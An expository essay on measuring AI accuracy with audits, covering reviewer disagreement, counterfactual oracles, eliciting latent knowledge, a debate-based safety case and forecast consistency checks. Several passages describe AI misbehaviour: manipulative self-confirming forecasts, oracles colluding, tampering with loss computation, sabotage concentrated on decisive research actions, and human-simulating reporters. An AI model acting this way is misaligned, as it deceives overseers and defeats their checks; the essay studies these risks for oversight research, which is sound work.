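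A bad allocation of labels can greatly increase the error of an accuracy estimate. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test by the model's stated confidence, then estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with the same number of labels in every group and 2.46 with labels allocated in proportion to group size. Neyman allocation with perfect knowledge of each group's variance reduced it only to 2.41. Models are often badly overconfident, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the stated confidence only determines the groups.

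The company has to estimate each group's error rate from a first round of audits. If a group had no errors in that round, the formula would assign it no more labels, which would leave the groups the company knows least about with too few labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) avoids this by assuming an error rate of $3/n$ for any group with no errors among its first $n$ labels.

### What disagreement between reviewers shows about the optimum

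The audit measures the assistant's loss, but the company also wants to know how much of that loss the assistant could avoid. So far, all of it has been avoidable, because the policy gives every question one correct answer and the officer always finds it. Now suppose several officers share the work and sometimes disagree. The reference label is then the verdict of an officer picked at random, so no model can match it every time.

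For a given question, let $q$ be the share of officers on the minority side, so that $q$ is at most one half. The best possible answer is the majority's, which is wrong with probability $q$. Two officers picked independently disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Since $1-q$ lies between one half and one,

$$q \le 2q(1-q) \le 2q.$$

Averaging over all questions turns $q$ into the lowest possible error rate, $e^*$, and the middle term into the overall rate of disagreement, $d$. Therefore

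$$\frac{d}{2} \le e^* \le d.$$

The optimum is near $d$ if the disagreements come from a few questions that split the officers evenly, and near $d/2$ if they come from occasional dissent across many questions.

The same bound appears in Thomas Cover and Peter Hart's result about the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. With unlimited data, the neighbour's label is effectively a second draw from the same distribution, so the classifier's error rate equals the probability that two draws differ. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2025) uses this step to show that the classifier's error is at most twice the optimum. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a study of website privacy, rearranges the inequality to estimate the lowest error any classifier could achieve.

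Suppose two officers independently label the same 2,000 questions and disagree on 60, so $d$ is 3%. The lowest possible error is then between 1.5% and 3%. If the assistant's error rate against a randomly picked officer is 4%, its excess loss is between 1 and 2.5 percentage points. Sampling error is almost a point for the 4% and about three-quarters of a point for $d$, so the true excess could be close to zero.

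More reviewers per question would narrow the range. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that if the probability of each label is known for a sample of questions, the average of the smaller probability is an unbiased estimate of the optimum. With only two reviewers, the smaller share is zero when they agree and one half when they disagree, so its average is $d/2$, the bottom of the range.

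The bound assumes yes-or-no labels, the 0–1 loss, and two officers who come from the same pool and do not confer. It also assumes the officers share no relevant information that the assistant lacks. If both know about a budget cut that the input doesn't mention, they may agree on every laundry claim while the assistant can only guess. The lowest possible error would then be above zero even though the officers never disagree.

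If the company's reference label is meant to be a considered verdict, careless slips cause the opposite problem by adding disagreement that more care would remove. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that much of the raw disagreement over whether texts were ironic or offensive was such noise. Its estimates also varied greatly with the method. For a dataset of emotion labels, its firmest conclusion was that at least about 33% of the measured error was irreducible.

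Agreement does not show that the officers are right, either. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that when one reviewer is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right, and derives an upper limit on their average accuracy. For two reviewers who agree on 97% of questions, the limit is 99.2%, but their actual accuracy could be far lower if they make the same mistakes.

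### Labelling blind or rating the answer

In a blind audit, the officer answers the question herself and the company compares her answer with the assistant's. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used this method to check an AI system that had classified 19,405 research papers. Its human reviewer saw the source text of 1,000 sampled papers but not the AI's labels or reasons. The alternative to a blind audit is to show the officer the assistant's answer and ask whether it is right.

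A blind label answers the question itself, so it can be reused to score next month's version of the assistant. A rating of a long answer applies only to that answer, but advice and code usually have to be rated anyway. Christiano's overseer gives feedback on a proposed action, which is closer to a rating than to a blind label.

If the officer has to see the assistant's answer, the company can at least measure how much seeing it affects the labels. Suppose the company splits 2,000 audits at random, and the officers find 40 errors in the 1,000 they label blind but only 25 in the 1,000 where they see the answer first. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 3. Even a clear difference could mean either that the answers swayed the officers or that the answers reminded them of rules they had forgotten. A more senior reviewer could go through the disputed cases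 to find out which.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Hiding the answer from the officer does not help when the label is a future event that the answer can change. Suppose the assistant also forecasts whether the finance department will pay each claim, and the finance clerks read the forecasts. A forecast of refusal might then lead the clerks to refuse the claim, which would make the forecast correct.

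*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove the reward for such self-confirming predictions. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides its answer from everyone. When this happens, an automated system stores the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

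If $F$ is the quantity to predict, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is $I_E\,S(F, o)$. The function $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as the negative of the squared error, whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected outcome. The best answer is therefore

$$o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E],$$

the outcome to expect if nobody reads the prediction. A manipulative answer earns nothing, because the oracle gets a reward only when there are no readers to manipulate. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the reward.

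In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast is public, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 earns 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them. Its error on those went to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

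By the same formula, a network that learned from public forecasts could converge to a forecast of 10.5 for that company, also with zero loss, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Both 6 and 10.5 are optimal against their own reference labels, but the forecast helps to produce only the outcome of 10.5.

The method works only if someone can find out the correct answer during an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, for example, researchers have to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Users also don't get to see the erased answers. The company could still show employees the assistant's answers to ordinary policy questions, because the officer's blind verdict doesn't depend on whether the employee reads them. It would have to withhold only the audited payment forecasts.

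Wei Dai argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that this proposal and Christiano's are essentially the same. In machine-learning terms, an erasure means that the current question has become a training example. In both proposals, the system keeps learning from randomly selected cases after release, and its output must not influence their labels. The label for an oracle can be any measurable event, and counterfactual oversight is the special case in which that event is a person's judgement.

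### Several oracles, tampered scores and captured labels

A comment on Dai's post describes how the protection could fail if several groups run their own oracles. When one oracle's forecast is erased, the others' forecasts are still public, so the oracles could learn from one another to make manipulative predictions. Suppose the company that would have made 6 has two oracles forecasting its profits, erasures are rare and independent, and profits respond to whichever forecast is public. Each oracle then learns from profits that the other's forecast has influenced, and both can settle on 10.5, the same forecast they could reach without erasures.

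The commenter's suggested remedy is for the groups to share a random number generator so that all the forecasts disappear together. That requires cooperation between groups that may be competitors. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that after an erasure, nobody should put the same question to a second oracle. The expense company would face the equivalent risk if an officer labelled blind but spent the rest of the day reading answers from another firm's assistant.

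Alex Turner objects to a different assumption, that the scoring is secure. A physical computer calculates the loss, and a capable system might tamper with it. One reply was that tampering should be much harder than in ordinary reinforcement learning if the computer merely stores the answer and measures its distance from an independent label. Another was that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not favour tampering. But until there is a chance to tamper, training cannot distinguish a model whose goal is an accurate answer from one whose goal is a low recorded loss. Even a model whose goal is accuracy might try to change the label. The discussion arrived at the strange requirement that a model minimise its loss while acting as if it could not affect the label. Dai originally wrote that such hacking "can't happen", but later added a note retracting the claim.

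This is a serious objection to relying on random audits to control a very capable system. It matters less for measuring today's expense assistant, which presumably has no access to the officer's records. Christiano acknowledges that any oversight requires the system to "go along with it", and argues that predicting the overseer adds only one more point of failure to the many existing ones.

Dai also worries that an oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI system will take over the source of its training labels, and so give answers that serve the new controller at the expense of its present user. The danger grows with the delay between answer and label. The company can reduce it by naming the officers in advance and collecting their verdicts within days, though a forecast about next year can't be labelled that soon.

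### Drift, rare disasters and low stakes

An audit's error rate applies only to the traffic it sampled. If a new travel policy raises the error rate from 4% to 10%, the company will find out quickly. Auditing 0.2% of questions gives about 460 labels a week, so the officer would find about 46 errors in a week instead of the usual 18. In that week, however, the assistant would give about 14,000 more wrong answers than usual. Christiano would keep labelling and retraining so that the assistant adapts. Dai points out that it might behave very badly while it is adapting.

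The company can tolerate knowing only the average rate of small errors, such as wrongly refused taxi fares, but an average is a poor guide to rare disasters. If a disaster occurs at rate $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ random audits is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate after $n$ clean audits. After 2,000 clean audits the limit is 0.15%, which still allows 1,500 disasters a month at a million queries a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean audits, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

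This does not contradict Christiano's guarantee, which rules out a systematic difference between audited and unaudited answers. A model that fails disastrously on one question in a million has the same failure rate in both groups, and it has a 99.8% chance of passing 2,000 audits. Auditing more of the risky questions helps only if the company can guess which questions will lead to disasters.

Christiano therefore limits the claim to what he calls low-stakes settings, where people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. *low stakes alignment* makes the condition more precise. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference in value that a single decision can make, and let $k$ be the number of decisions that pass before a new label can affect the model. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is for the total shortfall compared with an aligned model to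 be at most of order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

The average shortfall per decision then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of decisions halves it. The product $\rho k$ is the most damage the system can do before retraining, and the bound is useful only if $\rho k$ is small compared with the total at stake. If the company retrains monthly and loses at most $50 on a wrong answer, $\rho k$ is $50 million. Daily retraining would reduce it to about $1.7 million. The company could also lower $\rho$ by requiring a person to approve large claims.

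Nobody has proved that neural networks achieve this bound. The standard proof assumes developers can measure the value of each decision, and it covers only convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Christiano argues informally that networks should do about as well as the best model training can find, but says he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he described the expected pattern, in which the system can "do bad things for a while" on unfamiliar inputs until retraining corrects it.

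Retraining can correct only the errors that the overseer notices, so a commenter on the low-stakes post seems premature in considering this version of the alignment problem solved in practice. Christiano himself describes a world where every decision is low-stakes and things still go badly wrong, through thousands of small changes that no human understands well enough to object to.

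## Queries that human reviewers cannot judge reliably

An audit measures how often the assistant disagrees with the expense officer. If she is wrong about a question, the company will record a correct answer as an error.

Random mistakes on her part do limited damage. Suppose she gives the wrong verdict on a random share $\eta$ of questions, regardless of the question or the assistant's answer. If the assistant's true error rate is $L$, the error rate in the audit will be

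$$L(1-\eta) + (1-L)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)L.$$

With $L$ at 4% and $\eta$ at 5%, the audit would give 8.6%, more than double the true rate. A more accurate assistant would still get a lower figure, as long as the officer is right more than half the time. A company that knew $\eta$ could calculate the true rate from the audit figure.

Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose 10,000 of the month's million questions come with forged receipts that look genuine to the officer, although the image files contain traces that a model can detect. One assistant refuses these claims and another approves them, and both are right about everything else:

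| | Error rate in the audit | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that refuses the forged claims | 1% | 0 |
| Assistant that approves them | 0 | 1% |

In an audit of 2,000 questions, the officer would wrongly mark about 20 of the better assistant's answers as errors and none of the worse one's. Auditing more questions would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice. Training on her labels would teach the better assistant to approve forgeries.

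### The direct translator and the human simulator

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, studied an extreme version of this problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it holds internally. In the report's main thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owners watch through a camera. A network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any series of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the owners will see nothing wrong, but the predictor's internal state may still contain the information that the diamond is gone.

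The developers train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They can label only the scenarios they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those labels perfectly, as with the code classifier that Friedl and colleagues describe. One, a direct translator, gives the answer that the internal state supports. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

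Let $t(x)$ be the true answer to question $x$ and $h(x)$ the answer a person would give. The direct translator reports $t(x)$, and the human simulator reports $h(x)$. If $h(x) = t(x)$ on every training question, both reporters have zero loss. They differ only where $h(x) \neq t(x)$, and on those questions an audit would return $h(x)$ as the label. Adding harder questions to the training set can therefore make the problem worse, because if people mislabel even one of them, the human simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator. Training only on questions with reliable labels avoids this, but both reporters then have the same loss.

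The researchers looked for a term to add to the loss that would favour the direct translator, such as a penalty on complexity or computing time. For each such penalty, they could describe a situation in which the human simulator would be simpler or faster. These worst cases don't show that ordinary training produces human simulators, but they do mean that a low loss against human labels is no evidence against a model being a human simulator.

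### Debate as a way to assist the judge

The officer might refuse a forged receipt if somebody showed her the trace in the file. The company could therefore define the reference label as the verdict she would reach with help. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, the help comes from two AI systems that argue against each other in front of a human judge.

For example, one system might write a large change to a program while another looks for faults in it. They argue over one function, then over one step in that function, and finally over which version of a software library the program uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

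*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, perhaps by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The safety case excludes questions that involve value judgements.

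The agent learns through a game called prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the full rules, which in outline are:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
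3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgement settles the small claim that remains. If the prover named the right direction, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same amount.

The prover can also earn smaller rewards along the way when the estimator's probability for a claim is inconsistent with its probabilities for the subclaims.

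In older versions of debate, the opponent had to find the flaw in an argument, so a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose a fast test shows that a huge number is not prime, but nobody can work out its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible values of its smallest factor into ten ranges, and asserts of each range that it does not contain the factor. The opponent knows that one of the ten assertions is false but can't tell which. In the new game, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Whichever range the prover picks will probably be empty, so the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little.

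Since nobody has the true labels, Buhl and colleagues compare the agent's answers with those of a hypothetical process, which in effect supplies the reference labels. This process would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge every branch. It is infeasible to run, but a debate between strong players along one branch should give the same verdict, much as one game of Go is evidence of who the better player is.

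### The four claims and their support

The safety case depends on four claims:

| Claim | Support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where neither could score much better by changing its policy | Scores stop improving, and efficient algorithms exist for simpler games | Developers can't yet rule out that a model is avoiding high-scoring strategies |
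| Near any equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of questions | A proof for prover-estimator debate | The proof assumes stable arguments and takes human judgement as correct |
| After release, the error rate stays below a slightly higher $\varepsilon$ | Debates evaluate every answer, and developers keep retraining on the results | Retraining has to be frequent and correctly set up |
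| The deployment can tolerate an error rate of $\varepsilon$ | An estimate of how many bad actions serious harm would take | Subtle errors could add up, or separate runs could coordinate |

The claim about the error rate at equilibrium has the strongest mathematical support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\delta$ at any sufficiently close equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, some model of the permitted size could answer every subclaim correctly if asked. Second, the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability factor $s$ if the conclusion changes with probability at most $sp$ whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $p$.

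For instance, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the expected share of wrong ones is $p$, so the probability that a quarter or more are wrong is at most $4p$, and $s = 4$. An argument is more fragile when every step is essential. If an expense is allowable only if it meets 50 separate conditions, $s = 50$, and a 2% doubt about each condition could be enough to overturn the verdict.

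The theorem's requirements become much stricter as debates get deeper. With $d$ levels of subclaims, each condition may fail on at most a fraction $\delta/s^{d+1}$ of questions, and the debaters' scores must be within that same amount of their best possible scores. For an error rate of 1%, $\delta$ is 0.002, so if $s$ is 4 and $d$ is 3, each condition can fail on only about 8 questions in a million. These requirements are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a better proof might relax them. An earlier version of the proof had an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and fixed.

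If a correct argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it by assigning low probabilities to many subclaims. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat stability as necessary for useful answers, but think the system could be safe without it. They give no evidence that arguments in AI research are stable.

The more serious assumption is good human input. The theorem defines a correct answer through human judgements of the smallest claims, so it gives no protection if those judgements are systematically wrong. If people cannot recognise a forged receipt even after a debater points to the trace, debate will converge on their mistake. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, as the expense officer's did, but systematic errors must be kept small. In practice a model would simulate the judge, so developers would have to limit both the human's errors and the simulation's.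 They could test people on mathematics, where the answers are known, but people might make different mistakes in other fields.

Even a perfect judge of small claims could miss a faulty argument. A prover might use the same word in different senses in two subclaims, both of them true, and the judge would see only one of the subclaims. Prover-estimator debate has no defence against this.

### Tests of debate since the safety case

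Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI models as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single AI advocate did not improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

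The gain for people is encouraging, but they still chose wrongly between two statements 42% of the time. The debates did not break questions down as the safety case requires, and nobody had trained the debaters to win, so the study cannot confirm or refute the proposed error rate. The mixed results for AI judges matter because the safety case relies on a simulated human. Carro and colleagues also cite recent work in which debaters learned to exploit an AI judge, and the first evidence that debate training can reduce cheating for reward.

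A group of judges can correct one member's errors only if the others do not share them. Weighting people's votes by their confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when similar judges discussed a question, those in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model propose solutions to programming and logic problems with known answers. A critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker AI model judged it. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic said without checking it. Further rounds of argument added little after the first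 criticism. These results support the idea that criticism can improve a label, but the test covered only five pairs of models and used problems that a computer could check.

### What an error rate of 1% permits

Even if every other claim in the safety case holds, what an error rate of $\varepsilon$ implies for safety depends on which actions are wrong. Suppose the research agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and gets 1% of them wrong, or ten on average. Suppose also that ten of the 1,000 actions decide the paper's conclusion, for example by choosing which data to exclude, and that corrupting any three of these decisive actions would reverse it.

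If the errors are scattered at random, three or more will land on the ten decisive actions in about one run in 9,000. An agent sabotaging the research could place its errors on those actions and reverse the conclusion in every run, while keeping its error rate at 1% or less.

Buhl and colleagues assume this worst case, because the errors that survive debate are the ones that developers cannot see. If sabotage takes $Z$ bad actions in a run of $n$, an agent with average error rate $\varepsilon$ can sabotage at most a fraction

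$$\frac{\varepsilon n}{Z}$$

of its runs. At 1% the formula gives more than one, so it sets no limit. At 0.1%, the agent could still sabotage a third of its runs by behaving well in the rest. To keep sabotage below one run in 100, the developers would need an error rate of 0.003%. Alternatively, they could arrange the work so that sabotage takes many more bad actions, which is the low-stakes condition in another form.

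In the safety case, developers also run several debates on each finished paper and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of passing a faulty paper, five debates would all pass it one time in 100,000. If these failures all came from the same human blind spot, five debates would be no better than one. Buhl and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to overlook severe errors, so the errors that remained would be mostly minor. That seems plausible for honest mistakes, but an author who deliberately falsified results would choose the large claims.

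### How well experts and models judge research proposals

Buhl and colleagues worry that some research decisions are hard to defend by argument because they depend on a sense of what is worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models share that sense with experienced safety researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal.

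The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, and all the other models were within the range that guessing could produce. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance at 77% by checking each researcher's choice against scores from others who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher.

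With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same proposals appear in several pairs. The humans had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone. The models did poorly partly because they favoured whichever proposal best answered the question that had prompted it, though they had been instructed not to focus on this. Hiding that question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question. Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang's "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE..." (November 2026) reports a rerun in which two other new models scored near chance.

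Models do better when experiments supply the labels. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and measured how efficiently they chose experiments to solve them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the best expert attempt with less than half the computing. This is a different skill from choosing between proposals, so the two studies don't conflict. A low score on TASTE could mean that a model has poor judgement or that it disagrees with the researchers for good reasons, and only carrying out the proposals could help show which.

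### Expert disagreement and the single optimal answer

Before discussion, two of the researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for strongly confident judgements made after discussion. Among proposals written for the same question, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement to 83% but cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18. A developer can therefore get more reliable labels by dropping contested comparisons, but the loss then covers only the comparisons that experts find clear.

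As with the expense officers, disagreement limits how well any model could do. If two independently chosen researchers prefer the same proposal with probability $A$, a slightly tighter version of the earlier bound shows that the best possible prediction of one researcher's preference is right between

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

of the time. For the first impressions, $A$ is 0.53 and the optimum is between 53% and 62%, though sampling error could raise the upper figure to about 70%. For the final benchmark, an agreement rate of 77% gives a range of 77% to 87%. This is only a rough guide, since Baig and colleagues chose the labels for confidence and did not choose the checking scores that way. But it means that 77% isn't a ceiling, because a model that learned the majority view could beat a typical researcher.

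Predicting the experts' preferences optimally does not necessarily identify the best research. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More care or knowledge would remove these disagreements and bring the label closer to a single answer. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models. Those questions have answers that can only be found by doing the research.

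A further 21% arose because the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, or combined them differently. Suppose two researchers agree that one proposal scores 5 for importance and 2 for its chance of success, and that another scores 3 and 4. If one researcher gives importance 70% of the weight and the other gives it 30%, the first will prefer the first proposal, by 4.1 to 3.3, and the second will prefer the second, by 3.7 to 2.9. So there is no single optimal choice until someone decides how much importance should count.

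## Testing a model's answers against one another

A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right, as when an assistant allows a $60 taxi but refuses a $50 one. This test works because known relations hold between the reference labels, whatever the labels are. If the $60 taxi is allowable, the $50 one must be too. Answers that break this rule can't all match their labels, so zero loss requires consistency. Consistency doesn't guarantee zero loss, because an assistant that wrongly refuses both taxis also passes the test.

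Counting contradictions gives a lower limit on the number of errors, but no upper limit. Suppose the company tests 1,000 pairs of questions, using no question twice, and finds 30 contradictions. At least 30 of the 2,000 answers (1.5%) are then wrong. If the company wrote one question in each pair itself, all 30 errors might be in answers to questions that no employee asked.

### Consistency checks for forecasts

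Forecasts are a natural use for these checks, since their labels arrive late and probability theory supplies many relations between them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such relations. If $F(P)$ is the probability that a model gives to the event $P$, four of them are:

| Check | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
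| Negation | $F(P) + F(\text{not } P) = 1$ | 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation |
| Paraphrase | $F(P) = F(Q)$ if $P$ and $Q$ mean the same | 0.5 for a question and 0.6 for a rewording of it |
| Consequence | $F(P) \le F(Q)$ if $P$ implies $Q$ | 0.4 for a win by at least 5% and 0.3 for a win by at least 1% |
| Conjunction | $F(P) + F(Q) - 1 \le F(P \text{ and } Q) \le \min(F(P), F(Q))$ | 0.8 and 0.7 for two events, but 0.4 for both |

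To run the checks, Paleka and colleagues took questions from forecasting websites and news articles and had a language model write logically related ones. They asked the forecaster each question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

The size of a violation matters, because a forecaster that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next is only slightly inconsistent. One measure is how much money a bettor is certain to lose if she treats the forecaster's probabilities as fair prices. If the forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, she pays 1.2 for two tickets, each of which pays 1 if its event occurs. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 0.2 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees the other side a profit is called a Dutch book. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning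 that no probability distribution could produce them all.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. Here it is 0.1, since the profit of 0.2 comes from two bets of one unit each. They prove that this measure also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a change is the furthest that any one probability moves. Moving both forecasts from 0.6 to 0.5, a change of 0.1, would make them coherent.

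Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market whose prices respond to trades on a logarithmic scale. The guaranteed profit for the negation check is then

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{F(P)\,(1 - F(\text{not } P))} + \sqrt{(1 - F(P))\,F(\text{not } P)}\right).$$

For the two forecasts of 0.6, $V$ is 0.041. A pair fails the check if $V$ is at least 0.01, which is about the score for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The formula penalises inconsistencies more heavily when forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is off by 0.1, but they score 0.057.

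A violation also shows that some of the loss is avoidable. If the best possible forecast for the event is $m$, the best forecast for its negation is $1 - m$, and the average excess squared loss of the two 0.6 forecasts is

$$\frac{(0.6 - m)^2 + (0.6 - (1 - m))^2}{2} = 0.01 + (m - 0.5)^2.$$

So the forecaster is at least 0.01 above the optimal loss, whatever $m$ is, and nobody needs a label to work this out.

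### How well consistency predicted accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested versions of eight models from 2024 on events that had since resolved. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Across forecasters, the combined violation score correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on website questions and 0.49 on news questions. A statistical measure of violations, based on how much sampling noise could explain, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

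Individual checks varied widely in how well they tracked accuracy. The best was the conditional probability check, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. It requires the probability of $P$ times the probability of $Q$ given $P$ to equal the probability of both. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on website questions but −0.36 on news questions, where forecasters with more violations tended to be more accurate.

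Some of the correlation arises because better models do better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined violation score.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match among 15 more recent models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 logically related events, such as a stock's return the next day falling within a certain range, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The models' rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But the average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A developer could therefore remove most of a model's inconsistency and gain little accuracy.

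The way a question is asked also affects consistency. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models. A remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning increased the guaranteed profit, and some notes increased it about tenfold. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. A company whose users ask one question at a time should test its model the same way, because combining the questions may overstate the consistency those users get.

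These tests work even before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008. Nobody can yet score those forecasts for accuracy, but the guaranteed profits mean that the forecasts for each date cannot all be right.

### Forecasts that are consistent but poor

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It also passes all four checks in the table. It would fail the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, which may help explain why that check was more informative. But no set of checks can rule out every bad forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is perfectly coherent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

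An inconsistent forecaster can have a lower loss than a consistent one. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.2, another gives both 0.5, and the event happens. The inconsistent forecaster has an average squared loss of 0.025, and the consistent one has 0.25.

Repairing the inconsistencies does not reliably help either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove the arbitrage. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. Similarly, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced its violations by 15% overall but increased its negation violations by 46%.

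Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several repairs to forecasts from GPT-5.1. Moving each group of forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. (Their largest gain, 9.3%, came from a model that they trained partly on consistency.)

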